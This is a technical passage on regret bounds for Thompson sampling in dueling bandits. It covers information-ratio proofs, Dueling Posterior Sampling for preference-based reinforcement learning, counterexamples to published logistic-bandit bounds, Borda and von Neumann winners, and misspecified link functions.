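Russo and Van Roy's theorem for numerical rewards covers any prior and any finite set of actions, so it also covers duels if we treat each pair of arms as one action. The difficulty is choosing the reward. If a win by the first arm counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the pair (a,b) has a mean reward of q(a,b), and the best action is the most one-sided duel. When arms have utilities, that is the best arm against the worst. In the Bradley–Terry example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, Thompson sampling would settle on the top arm against the bottom one, which it beats 88% of the time. Regret relative to that pair would be small, as the theorem guarantees, but half of the arms played would be the worst available, and the average shortfall in win probability would stay at 0.19 per round.

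Crediting both arms with their own wins doesn't help either. Every duel has one winner and one loser, so every pair earns the same total.

The proof for numerical rewards assumes that the reward is a known function of what the learner observes. In a duel, the regret depends on how each arm would do against the best arm, which may not be in the duel. A proof for duels therefore needs another way to connect the regret to the observed outcome.

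### A proof from symmetry

For double posterior sampling, a direct calculation supplies the connection, provided that the prior makes it certain that a Condorcet winner exists. Call this winner A*, and let p(a) be the posterior probability that arm a is the winner. In each round the learner draws two arms, A and B, independently from p. The regret is the average of the two arms' shortfalls in win probability. Since A and B have the same distribution, this average has the same expected value as B's shortfall alone:

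r = E[q(A*,B)] − 1/2.

The number 1/2 is also the average of q over the duels that the learner actually plays. The pair (a,b) is exactly as likely as the pair (b,a), and q(a,b) + q(b,a) = 1, so E[q(A,B)] = 1/2. Therefore

r = E[q(A*,B)] − E[q(A,B)].

In words, the expected regret is how much more often the first arm would win if the best arm took its place. By probability matching, A and A* have the same distribution given the history, and both are independent of B. They differ only in that A* depends on the true preference matrix and A does not. Write

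s(a,b,c) = E[q(a,b) | A* = c] − E[q(a,b)]

for the change in a's expected chance of beating b if the learner were to discover that c is the best arm. Then

r = Σ_a Σ_b p(a)·p(b)·s(a,b,a).

The choice of arms carries no information about A* by itself, so the information g comes only from the outcome. As in the numerical proof, g is an average of relative entropies, and Pinsker's inequality gives

g ≥ 2·Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c p(a)·p(b)·p(c)·s(a,b,c)².

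Keep only the terms in which the best arm c is one of the two duellists. Swapping a and b changes the sign of s but not its square, so the terms with c = a have the same total as the terms with c = b. The two sets overlap only when a = b, where s is zero. This leaves

g ≥ 4·Σ_a Σ_b p(a)²·p(b)·s(a,b,a)².

To bound r², first use the fact that the square of an average over opponents is at most the average of the squares. Then apply Cauchy–Schwarz to the K terms for each opponent:

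r² ≤ Σ_b p(b)·(Σ_a p(a)·s(a,b,a))² ≤ K·Σ_a Σ_b p(a)²·p(b)·s(a,b,a)² ≤ (K/4)·g.

The information ratio is therefore at most K/4. The rest of the numerical proof applies unchanged, because the total information about A* still cannot exceed its entropy:

E[regret] ≤ ½·√(K·H(A*)·T) ≤ ½·√(K·T·ln K).

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 240 for duels and 339 for numerical rewards. This comparison favors duels because a shortfall in win probability cannot exceed 1/2, while a numerical reward can fall short by 1. As a share of the largest possible loss, the bounds are 4.8% for duels and 3.4% for rewards.

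For each opponent b, the term with a = b is zero, so only K − 1 terms matter and the ratio is at most (K − 1)/4. This constant is the best possible. Suppose one arm beats every other with probability 1/2 + x, the others are evenly matched, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Then the first-round regret is x·(1 − 1/K). A duel between different arms gives information only if one of them is the good arm, which with ten arms happens in only about a fifth of such duels. For small x, the expected information in the round is about 4x²·(1 − 1/K)/K, so the ratio approaches (K − 1)/4 as x shrinks.

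The calculation requires no utilities or link function, and the preferences among the arms other than the best one can form a cycle. The calculation does require exact posterior draws, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that replaces the posterior with a Laplace approximation. Without a Condorcet winner, the algebra still works for any target arm the learner chooses, such as a Copeland winner. But r can then be negative, and a small r no longer shows that the learner is choosing well.

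### Duels of an arm with itself

The earlier example of two arms with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 has a simple counterpart, in which the better arm wins 70% of its duels and the learner starts with no idea which arm is better. The second draw is the worse arm half the time, and the worse arm falls short by 0.2, so the expected regret is 0.1. The two draws differ in half of the rounds. A duel between different arms gives 0.0823 nats, exactly as a single pull did in the numerical version, and a duel of an arm with itself gives nothing. The expected information is therefore 0.0411 nats and the ratio is

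0.1² / 0.0411 = 0.243.

The general bound K/4 is 0.5, and the sharper bound (K − 1)/4 is 0.25.

The ratio stays low even when most duels are uninformative because they compare an arm with itself. A and A* have the same distribution and are both independent of B, so the probability that the two arms differ equals the probability that B is not the best arm. A learner that often duels an arm with itself therefore has little expected regret. For example, if one arm has a posterior probability of 0.99 of being the best, both probabilities are 1.98%, the expected regret has fallen to 0.004, and the ratio is 0.236.

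These duels add regret in a way that a bound of order √T does not show. In this example, the expected regret of a round is always 0.2 times the probability that the two arms differ, so the total is 0.2 times the expected number of duels between different arms. With numerical rewards, the learner kept learning while playing the better arm, and her total regret never exceeded 1.67. With duels, she can learn only by playing the worse arm as well. Each duel between different arms raises the log-odds of the truth by 0.339 nats on average, but these duels become rarer as she grows more certain. Their number grows roughly as ln T/0.339, so the regret is about 0.59·ln T, or around 4 after 1,000 rounds, compared with the general bound of 18.6.

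Redrawing the second arm until it differs from the first would make every round informative, but it would also mean playing the worse arm in every round. In this example, the regret would stay at exactly 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, no matter how much the learner had learned.

### From win probability to utility

When arms have utilities, a bound on lost utility may be more useful than a bound on the shortfall in win probability, because that shortfall is nearly the same for a bad arm and a terrible one.

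Suppose an arm's utility lies x below the best arm's. With a logistic link, its shortfall in win probability is σ(x) − 1/2. This curve rises steeply from zero and then flattens, so the ratio of x to σ(x) − 1/2 increases with x. If no gap is larger than D, then

x ≤ [D / (σ(D) − 1/2)] · (σ(x) − 1/2).

Because the inequality holds for both arms in every round, the total utility regret is at most D/(σ(D) − 1/2) times the regret in win probability. This factor is close to 4 when D is small, 5.3 when D is 2, 10.1 when D is 5, and about 2D when D is large. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and gaps of at most 5, the bound on utility regret is about 2,430, out of a possible 50,000.

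The factor would be far larger if the proof relied on the smallest slope of the logistic curve. At x = 5 the slope is only 0.0066, and dividing by it would give a factor of 150. The proof can avoid this because regret compares each arm with the best one, which involves the whole rise of the curve from zero to x, including the steep part near zero.

A Gaussian prior puts some probability on arbitrarily large gaps, so no finite D is an upper limit on all of them. One can still choose a finite D, but then each round adds to the bound the expected amount by which the largest gap exceeds D. With a linear link, no D is needed because lost utility is proportional to lost win probability.

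### Many arms with shared features

The bound of K/4 is of little use when there are a thousand films to choose from. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows a regret of about 4,160 out of a possible 5,000. For numerical rewards, Russo and Van Roy replaced the number of arms with the number of features, d. The same is possible for duels if the link is linear.

Let x_a be the feature vector of arm a and θ the unknown weights, scaled so that

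q(a,b) = 1/2 + θ·(x_a − x_b).

Let δ_c be the change in the expected value of θ if the learner were to discover that c is the best arm. Then s(a,b,c) is just (x_a − x_b)·δ_c. Dong and Van Roy give a version of the numerical proof that arranges such products in a matrix, and their method carries over. Put √(p(a)·p(c))·(x_a − x̄)·δ_c in row a and column c, where x̄ is the average feature vector under p. The diagonal adds up to r. The information is at least four times the sum of the squared entries, because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. The rank of the matrix is at most d, so

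r² ≤ d · (sum of squared entries) ≤ (d/4)·g.

For a thousand films with five features, the ratio is at most 1.25, and the bound for 10,000 rounds falls from about 4,160 to 294.

The opponent B can be drawn from any distribution that depends only on the history, not just the posterior. The squared difference between A and B is still on average at least the variance of A, so the ratio for the first arm's regret is at most d/2. Drawing the opponent from the posterior halves this bound, but the first arm has a guarantee even if the opponent is fixed or changes over time. The opponent's own regret would need a separate argument.

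### The proof for Dueling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) bases its proof for a harder problem on a one-sided ratio of this kind. The learner acts in episodes of h steps, in an environment with S states and A actions. It runs two episodes, and a person then says which one they prefer. The learner has to treat this single preference as evidence about everything that happened in both episodes, which the paper calls the credit assignment problem.

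In their model, each state-action pair has an unknown reward, and an episode's utility is the sum of the rewards along the way. An episode's features are therefore the number of times it visited each of the S·A pairs. The link is linear, so the probability that the second episode wins is 1/2 plus its utility minus the first episode's, with utilities scaled so that the difference never exceeds 1/2.

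Before each comparison, the algorithm uses posterior sampling for reinforcement learning to choose two policies independently, then runs one episode with each. It draws the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It draws the rewards from a Gaussian that it fits by Bayesian linear regression.

In the proof, Novoseller and colleagues fix the distribution of the first policy and treat it as an opponent. They compare the actual outcome of the comparison with the outcome if the second policy had been the best one, π*. With a linear link the opponent's utility cancels, because

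When π* and policy 2 are each compared with the same opponent, the opponent's utility cancels in the difference between the two utility gaps: (utility of π* − utility of opponent) − (utility of policy 2 − utility of opponent) = utility of π* − utility of policy 2.

The expected difference in outcome therefore equals the second policy's regret. The cancellation fails with a logistic link, because a given difference in utility changes the win probability less against a much stronger or much weaker opponent than against an equal one.

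The one-sided information ratio uses this regret alone, with π* in place of A*. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the ratio is at most S·A/2. This has the same form as the d/2 for linear rewards, with one feature for every combination of state and action. A policy chooses an action for every state and step, so there are at most A^(S·h) deterministic ones, and the entropy of π* is at most S·h·ln A. If N comparisons give the second policy T = N·h steps in total, its regret is at most

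√((S·A/2)·S·h·ln A·N) = S·√(A·T·ln A/2).

In the real algorithm the opponent's distribution changes as the learner gathers data. The paper handles this by proving that both policies converge to the best one. Suppose the learner visited some combination of state and action only finitely often. Her uncertainty about its reward would then stop shrinking, so sooner or later she would draw a reward high enough to send her back, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that the reward estimates sharpen in every direction that affects the choice of policy. With both policies converging, the one-sided bound holds in the limit for each, and doubling it gives the final rate:

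S·√(2·A·T·ln A).

Novoseller and colleagues gave what was, to their knowledge, the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. They based their proof on the information ratio because the usual proofs for linear bandits assume that the learner gets direct evidence about every option that adds to its regret.

The rate is asymptotic, so it is weaker than the bounds for bandits. The ratio eventually falls to S·A/2, but the theorem does not specify how many comparisons this takes. The earlier comparisons add a constant to the regret, and without knowing that constant one cannot calculate a guarantee for, say, 500 comparisons. The main cause is the unknown transition probabilities. If the learner knew them from the start, the one-sided bound against a fixed opponent would hold for every T. Novoseller and colleagues expect the problem to be mild in practice, since the learner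 sees every transition directly and should learn the environment much faster than the rewards. Their proof also takes a limit because the opponent changes. Bandits with a linear link need no limit for this reason, because the direct calculation above allows the opponent's distribution to depend on the history in any way.

The proof also does not match the algorithm. The bound on the ratio uses probability matching, which requires exact draws from the posterior. The algorithm draws the rewards from a Gaussian deliberately widened by a factor β, because the proof of convergence needs the extra spread. With ten states, five actions, episodes of 20 steps and a failure probability of 5%, the published upper limit on β after 1,000 comparisons is about 26 at the paper's largest noise setting, before adding a term for the size of the rewards. Even without the widening, the Gaussian would not be the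 exact posterior, since a preference has only two possible outcomes. The arguments about the ratio and convergence therefore apply to different sampling distributions. Both distributions eventually favour the best policy, but that alone does not establish the rate.

The rate also becomes informative only after many comparisons. On the paper's scale, the two policies together can lose at most 1 per comparison. In the problem with ten states, five actions and 20 steps, S·√(2·A·T·ln A) exceeds the maximum total loss until the learner has made about 32,000 comparisons, and few people would answer that many questions.

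### Logistic links

The matrix argument fails for Bradley–Terry preferences, which have a logistic link. The posterior average of σ(θ·x) is not linear in the features x, so the matrix may have rank greater than d. The K/4 bound still holds because its proof doesn't use the link. A natural starting point for a bound that depends on d is the logistic bandit, in which the learner plays a single arm a and receives a reward of 1 with probability σ(β·θ·x_a), and 0 otherwise. The features x_a and weights θ lie in the unit ball, and β sets how sharply the probability changes with θ·x_a.

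A duel against a fixed opponent b is a logistic bandit whose actions have features x_a − x_b and whose reward is a win over b. If arms have utilities, a* is the best action against every opponent. By the symmetry argument, the regret of double posterior sampling is the win probability of a* minus that of the learner's arm, averaged over opponents drawn from the posterior. The information in a duel is an average over the same opponents, so any bound on the information ratio that holds for all of these logistic bandits also holds for the duel.

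Dong and Van Roy conjectured such a bound, d/2 for every value of β. Their proof for other link functions requires the noise to have the same distribution for every action. Binary outcomes violate this condition because the result of an even contest varies more than that of a lopsided one. As evidence for the conjecture, they generated 100 random actions and parameters for each dimension from 2 to 20, with β between 0.1 and 100, computed the ratio exactly, and found that it was always below d/2.

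A direct calculation shows that the conjecture fails in three dimensions. The counterexample has ten arms spaced evenly around a circle. Arm i has features (s·cos t_i, s·sin t_i, −h), where t_i is its angle, s² = 10/19 and h² = 9/19. The ten possible weight vectors are the same except that the last coordinate is +h. The product of an arm with its own weight vector is then 1/19, and its product with any other is at most −0.048. With β = 1,000, one arm almost always yields a reward and the other nine almost never do. If all ten are equally likely to be the good one, the first-round regret is 0.9 and the information is 0.325 nats, so the ratio is 2.49, above the conjectured limit of 1.5. Random actions are unlikely to form this arrangement, so the simulations had little chance of finding it.

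The same ten arms are an easy problem for duels. In a duel between two bad arms, the one closer to the best arm on the circle wins, so the result rules out about half of the candidates for best arm. The expected regret is 0.45 and the information is 0.568 nats, so the information ratio is only 0.36. When the link is nearly a step function, a reward shows only whether an arm is good enough, but a duel still ranks two arms that are not. The counterexample to the conjecture for rewards therefore does not settle whether a similar bound holds for duels.

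More recent work claims to have proved a bound that depends on d. Most earlier regret bounds for logistic bandits contain a factor of e^β, which is 148 when β is 5, even though a steeper link should make good arms easier to recognise. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, report that the information ratio is at most 4.5·d/α², whatever β is. Here α is the alignment constant. For each possible weight vector, take the largest product θ·x_a over all arms; α is the smallest of these values. From this they derive a bound on regret of order

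(d/α)·√(T·log(βT/d)),

which grows only with the logarithm of β and doesn't depend on the number of arms.

A larger version of the circle example contradicts the ratio bound as stated. In 201 dimensions, more than 10^11 arms can each have an inner product of 1/7 with their own weight vector and at most −1/7 with every other weight vector. Standard results on error-correcting codes guarantee that enough such vectors exist. With β = 1,000, one arm almost always gives a reward and the rest almost never do, so the learner can do no better than try them one by one. If 10^11 arms are equally likely to be the best, the ratio in the first round is about 4 billion, while the published bound, with α = 1/7, is about 44,000.

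A 2019 bound by Dong, Ma and Van Roy is consistent with this example. It shows that the ratio is at most 100·max(d, η)/α² for β below 2. The fragility dimension η is the size of the largest set of weight vectors for which each one's best arm is a poor choice under all the others. In the example, η equals the number of arms. Gouverneur and colleagues consider it an improvement that their bound does not include η, since η can grow exponentially with d, but the example shows that some such quantity is necessary in general. The example does not affect the special case in which every possible weight vector is also an arm.

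The 2024 ratio bound would be useless for duels even if it held. Against an opponent b, α becomes the smallest possible margin of the best arm over b, which is zero if b is the best arm under some possible weight vector. Posterior sampling draws only such opponents, so α is always zero and the bound is infinite.

Two other parts of the paper hold up better. One is a correction. Gouverneur and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper took its regret bound from Dong and Van Roy's rate-distortion theorem, which needs the ratio of the imaginary, compressed algorithm, while the 2019 paper had bounded the ratio of ordinary Thompson sampling. The other is a replacement for that theorem, which works with the ordinary ratio. Round θ to the nearest point of a grid, so that it moves by at most ε. The log-probability of any outcome then changes by at most βε, and so each round gives at most βε more information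 about θ than about its rounded version θ_ε. If the ratio is at most Γ on average, the regret is at most

√(Γ·T·(H(θ_ε) + βεT)).

This step carries over to Bradley–Terry duels with 2β in place of β, because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either one. The entropy term then no longer requires a finite number of arms, but Γ still does. With Γ = K/4, the step barely improves the bound, since the entropy of A* is at most ln K. A useful bound for very many arms would also need a value of Γ for logistic duels that depends on d instead of K, and neither paper provides one.

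## Counterexamples and lower bounds

The K/4 bound for duels assumes a guaranteed Condorcet winner, regret measured in win probability against that winner, and exact posterior draws from a correct model. When one of these conditions fails, posterior sampling can take an extremely long time to find the best arm, and in some problems it never finds it.

### A winner by narrow margins

In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) describe a problem whose Condorcet winner is hard to identify. Arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 beats every arm except arm 1 with probability 1. The sampler keeps a separate Beta posterior for each pair of arms and draws all the win probabilities independently. It then chooses the arm that beats the most others in the draw as the first arm of the duel.

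With ten arms, suppose the learner has established that arm 2 beats arms 3 to 10 but has no data on arm 1. Arm 2 wins eight comparisons in every draw, and a ninth whenever the draw puts it ahead of arm 1. Each of arm 1's nine comparisons is a coin toss. Arm 1 is picked only if it wins all nine, or wins eight including the one against arm 2 and then wins the tie-break, which has a probability of about 5/512, or 1%. Even a learner who knew for certain that arm 1 beats arm 2 would pick arm 1 first in only about 2% of rounds, because arm 1 would still have to win at least seven of its other eight comparisons.

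The coin tosses stay nearly fair for a long time. After n duels between two closely matched arms, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. After a million duels this is 0.0005, so a margin of 0.001 is two standard errors. Arm 1 has eight such close matchups, with arms 3 to 10, and the sampler runs them mainly in the rare rounds when it picks arm 1 first. If that happens in 2% of rounds, a million duels for each matchup would take 400 million rounds in total, although the rate rises as evidence accumulates.

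The sampler's Bayesian inference is correct. If the pairs are independent, an arm that beats eight of its nine rivals probably does beat the most rivals. But the sampler's prior does not include the premise that a Condorcet winner exists. Under independent priors, ten arms have a Condorcet winner with probability 10/512, or about 2%, while the symmetry argument for duels requires a probability of one. A learner who knew that a Condorcet winner exists would need only one result to identify it, because once arm 1 has beaten arm 2, every arm except arm 1 has a known defeat.

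Even with that knowledge, the learner would be slow to get the result. It would initially give arm 1 a 1 in 257 chance of being the winner, because this requires nine favourable results for arm 1 and only one for arm 2. Double posterior sampling would therefore seldom play the two against each other. The Bayesian guarantee can still hold because such matrices are rare under the prior and the learner loses only 0.001 of win probability each time it plays arm 2.

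The regret is much larger when measured, as Wu and Liu do, by the share of rivals that an arm beats. Arm 2 beats eight of its nine rivals, so it falls short by 1/9, or about 0.11. Playing arm 2 against itself for a million rounds would add 1,000 to the regret in win probability and 111,000 in Wu and Liu's measure. They drop arm 2 once confidence bounds on its duels with arm 1 show that it cannot beat every rival. This replaces nine hard comparisons with one, but that one still takes around eight million duels at a margin of 0.001.

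Wu and Liu add in a footnote that the Borda winner may be a better target in this case. On average, arm 2 wins 94% of its duels and arm 1 wins 50.1%, so few people would want the learner to settle on arm 1.

### Borda winners and uninformative duels

A learner seeking the Borda winner can face a worse problem. Suppose arms 1 and 2 tie, and one of them beats arm 3 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The stronger arm has a Borda average of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70, the weaker one has 0.55, and arm 3 has 0.25.

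Arm 3 cannot be the Borda winner, so double posterior sampling never plays it. The duels it plays involve only arms 1 and 2 and are fair coin tosses under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at one half forever, unlike in the numerical example with a revealing action, where Thompson sampling learned slowly by trying the ordinary actions. Each arm played is the weaker of arms 1 and 2 half of the time. When regret averages the two arms in a duel, the expected regret is therefore ½ × 0.15 = 0.075 per round, or 750 over 10,000 rounds.

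The symmetry argument fails here because it writes regret in terms of duels against opponents drawn from the posterior, whereas a Borda average weights all opponents equally, including those the posterior has ruled out.

The learner can solve the problem by deliberately playing arm 3. A duel between arms 1 and 3 has an expected regret of 0.26. After 50 such duels, a learner who chooses the more likely hypothesis is wrong less than 1% of the time. If she then plays her chosen arm against itself, her total expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 20.

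In larger problems, information of this kind is expensive for every algorithm. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, divide K arms into a good half and a bad half. Arms in the same half tie with each other, and good arms beat bad ones with probability 0.9. One special good arm beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε and is therefore the Borda winner. To find it, the learner has to match good arms against bad ones, and each of these duels has a regret of about 0.2, however small ε is. Finding the special arm takes a number of duels of order K/ε². A learner who doesn't find it loses an amount of order ε in every round. Setting ε to about (K/T)^(1/3) balances the two costs and gives a lower bound on regret of order

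K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With ten arms and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 21,500, ignoring constants, while √(KT), the usual order of regret for numerical rewards, is about 3,200. Saha and colleagues mainly study preferences that an adversary can change over time, but their proof uses a fixed preference matrix. It also draws the special arm at random, so the bound applies even to a Bayesian learner with exactly the right prior.

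Their algorithm for the upper bound resembles double posterior sampling in that it draws both arms independently from the same distribution, which favours arms with high estimated Borda scores. Unlike double posterior sampling, it gives each draw a fixed chance of being uniform over all the arms, about 2.8% for ten arms and a million rounds. These uniform draws are enough to keep its regret below 6·(K·ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

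Saha and colleagues show that if the best Borda average exceeds all others by a fixed gap Δ, the regret is of order K/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor, compared with K/Δ for numerical rewards. With numerical rewards, each exploratory pull adds less regret when the gap is smaller, but in their hard Borda problem each informative duel adds the same regret whatever the gap.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, for problems in which each pair of arms has d known features. Their hard case has 2^(d+1) arms, half of them good and half bad. The good arms tie with one another and differ only in how often they beat the bad ones, and the lower bound on regret is of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, eliminating bad arms reduces the regret from further exploration. Here the learner needs the bad arms until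 she has finished exploring, so an algorithm that explores first and then commits to one arm is close to optimal. Wu and colleagues give one that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. When the number of arms K is far smaller than 2^d, a different choice of the algorithm's settings lowers its regret bound to order (d·log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

No utility model can produce these hard cases, because two arms that tie must have equal utilities and therefore do equally well against any third arm. Wu and colleagues point out that if utilities exist, Borda regret is at most a constant multiple of utility regret, and algorithms with utility regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, have existed since 2021.

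### Partial monitoring

The difference between √T and T^(2/3) fits a general classification from partial monitoring, where the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. The learner knows what loss and feedback each combination of action and outcome produces, but sees only the feedback, not the outcome or the loss. For example, a shop that sets a price finds out whether a customer bought the product, but not how much the customer would have paid.

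Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utlity-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, set out the four possible classes for finite games, here without logarithmic factors:

| Class | Best possible regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever the outcomes |
| Easy | √T | Near-best actions are enough to compare the leading candidates |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Some comparison of leading candidates needs worse actions |
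| Hopeless | T | No set of actions can settle some comparison |

Two actions are neighbours if some mixture of outcomes makes both best and a slight change in that mixture determines which one remains best. The game is easy if, for every pair of neighbours, the learner can estimate the difference in their losses using only actions that are also best whenever both neighbours are.

Gajane and Urvoy apply this test to duels in which each arm has a value of 0 or 1 in each round. The learner earns the average of her two arms' values and sees a win, a loss or a tie. This feedback doesn't determine her earnings, since every duel is a tie whether all the arms are worth 0 or all are worth 1. But a duel between arms i and j shows the difference between their values exactly, and replacing i with j in a pair changes her earnings by half that difference. When i and j are both best, the duel between them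 is also a best action, so the game is easy and the attainable rate is √T.

The learner does not need to see ties. If a coin toss decides each tie, arm i beats arm j with probability (1 + value of i − value of j)/2, which is the linear link, so the win rate still reveals the average difference. The restriction to values of 0 or 1 matters more. Suppose arm A is always worth 0.5, and arm B is worth x in 60% of rounds and nothing in the rest. B wins 60% of its duels with A whether x is 0.6 or 1. But B is worth 0.36 on average in the first case, which makes A better, and 0.6 in the second, which makes B better. No duel can tell the two cases apart, so the game is hopeless, and any learner loses at least 0.058 per arm per round in at least one of them.

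By the same test, Borda regret is in the hard class when there are three or more arms. At a boundary where two arms tie for the highest Borda average, the best actions are duels between those two, which give no information about how either would do against a third.

The classification gives the best rate that some algorithm can achieve as T grows, but posterior sampling may not achieve it. In the three-arm Borda example, posterior sampling has regret of order T, although T^(2/3) is possible. General algorithms for partial monitoring also scale poorly with the number of arms. Gajane and Urvoy report that the best of them guarantee regret of order K√T on duels, because they treat the roughly K²/2 pairs as separate actions. A specialised algorithm, REX3, achieves √(KT).

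### Preferences that form a cycle

If each arm loses to some other arm, the learner can aim for the von Neumann winner, the lottery over arms that Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. If w(a) is its probability of picking arm a, then

Σ_a w(a)·q(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every arm b.

Suppose two players pick arms a and b, where the first player's payoff is q(a,b) − 1/2 and the second's is the negative of that. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage when both play well. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then always a lottery over the arms that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent plays.

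In the earlier matrix of arms W, X, Y and Z, the von Neumann winner puts probability 8/11 on W, 2/11 on X and 1/11 on Z. It ties with each of those three arms and beats Y 52.7% of the time. Z has the lowest Borda average, but it gets positive probability because it is the only arm that beats W.

The natural extension to posterior sampling is to draw a preference matrix, calculate its von Neumann winner and pick both arms from that lottery. Each arm's chance of being picked for a given place is then its average weight in the lottery under the posterior, the counterpart of probability matching. This would also loosen Wu and Liu's trap, because the lottery takes account of margins, which a count of wins ignores. Suppose that, in one draw, arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.51, arm 3 beats arm 1 with probability 0.51, and arm 2 always beats arm 3. The lottery over these three arms gives arm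 1 a weight of 96%.

Regret also needs a new definition. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) defines it by an arm's expected result against the von Neumann winner. A learner who plays W in every round then has zero regret, because W ties with the von Neumann winner, even though Z beats W 60% of the time. The duality gap is a stricter measure that adds up what each player could gain by switching to the best reply. If both players always choose W, the gap is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

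*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) analyses this kind of sampling for the duality gap. The learner first plays every pair of actions once. In each later round, it draws a payoff matrix from the posterior, finds an equilibrium of the sampled game and draws both players' actions from that equilibrium. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected total gap grows in proportion to √T, or at most in proportion to log T when the equilibrium is a single pair of actions. A Condorcet winner played against itself is such an equilibrium.

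The rates differ because a learner can identify a single best pair exactly but can only estimate the weights of a lottery. After t rounds, her weights are off by an amount of order 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T over T rounds. Abe and colleagues calculate that for three actions with equal weights and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total gap approaches 4.1·√T, which would be about 415 after 10,000 rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √T growth in the worst case.

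The proof is for payoffs with Gaussian noise and a separate unknown for each pair of actions. In a duel the outcomes are binary, and q(a,b) determines q(b,a), so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The requirement of a unique equilibrium also excludes some matrices with ties.

The learner in this analysis controls both players. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) shows what can happen when she controls only one. Each player has two actions, and one of the four payoffs is +1 or −1 with equal prior probability. The true value is +1, but the opponent knows this and always plays the row that doesn't contain it, so the learner's posterior never changes. In half of the rounds she samples −1 from the posterior and mixes her two actions equally, and so she loses 1 in a quarter of all rounds. An upper-confidence-bound rule avoids this because it uses the favourable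 value until the data contradict it, and its regret is of order √T, up to a logarithm, against any opponent. This suggests caution in using Thompson sampling for duels where someone else chooses one of the two options.

### The wrong link function

Suppose the learner assumes Bradley–Terry preferences but the true win probabilities follow some other pattern. Let f(a,b) be the share of duels between arms a and b. As the number of duels grows, the average log-likelihood of any set of utilities u settles at a constant minus

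Σ f(a,b)·D(q(a,b) ‖ σ(u(a) − u(b))),

where D is the relative entropy between the true and predicted outcomes of a duel. If the shares f settle down, the posterior therefore concentrates on the utilities that make this sum smallest. It can become completely certain of utilities that predict many of the duels badly.

For the logistic link, setting the derivatives to zero shows that, at the limit, each arm's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs duel equally often, arms with more wins must have higher fitted utilities, so the posterior ranks the arms by their Borda averages. If W's chance of beating Z in the earlier matrix is raised to 0.51, W is the Condorcet winner, but the posterior would concentrate on X as the best arm.

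When the learner compares some pairs more than others, the limit can be wrong even if the arms have true utilities. Take four arms with utilities of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 and a linear link. Arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 0.75, arm 3 beats arm 4 with probability 0.75, and arm 2 beats arm 4 with probability 0.975. Suppose the learner starts with 1,000 duels for each of these pairs and none for the others. The fitted logistic model places arm 1 ln 3 + ln 3 = 2.20 above arm 4 and arm 2 ln 39 = 3.66 above arm 4. It therefore gives arm 1 a 19% chance of beating arm 2, but the true probability is 52.5%.

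The error is more than six posterior standard deviations from zero, so double posterior sampling would almost never pick arm 1 again. It would play arm 2 against itself and lose 0.025 of win probability per round. A few thousand direct duels between arms 1 and 2 would correct the ranking, but the sampler would almost never play them. A learner can guard against this by comparing the leading arms directly before relying on the model, or by giving each pair its own posterior, which requires estimating many more numbers.

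There is little experimental evidence on how much this matters. Wu and colleagues tested an algorithm designed for a linear link on preferences generated with a logistic one, which they had fitted to crowd workers' comparisons of 100 historical events. It performed about as well as their algorithm for the logistic link. But they used only one dataset, and the algorithm could not have become stuck as a posterior sampler can, because it updates arm weights from estimated Borda scores and always keeps some uniform exploration.

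### Information-directed sampling for duels

In several of these examples, posterior sampling fails because it never accounts for what a duel would reveal. Information-directed sampling is designed to do so. Kirschner and Krause (2021) adapted it to duels in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*. They assume that each arm x has a utility f(x), and that a duel returns a number whose mean is the difference between the two utilities. A binary duel with a linear link satisfies this if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

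The algorithm repeats the following steps in each round:

1. It fits f to all the observed differences by kernel regression, a form of least squares that treats similar arms as having similar utilities. The arm with the highest fitted utility becomes the leader.
2. For every other arm z, it calculates the estimated shortfall g(z) of z behind the leader and the variance v(z) of that estimate. The true shortfall then lies within √(β·v(z)) of g(z) with high probability, where β sets the level of confidence.
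3. It finds the most that the leader could plausibly be losing to any rival, r = max[√(β·v(z)) − g(z)], or zero if no rival could be ahead. Each arm then gets a cautious regret estimate of G(z) = r + g(z).
4. It measures the information from a duel between the leader and z as I(z) = log(1 + v(z)).
5. It chooses a challenger z and a probability p that minimise [(1 − p)·r + p·G(z)]² / (p·I(z)).
6. With probability p it plays the leader against the challenger. Otherwise it plays the leader against itself and learns nothing.

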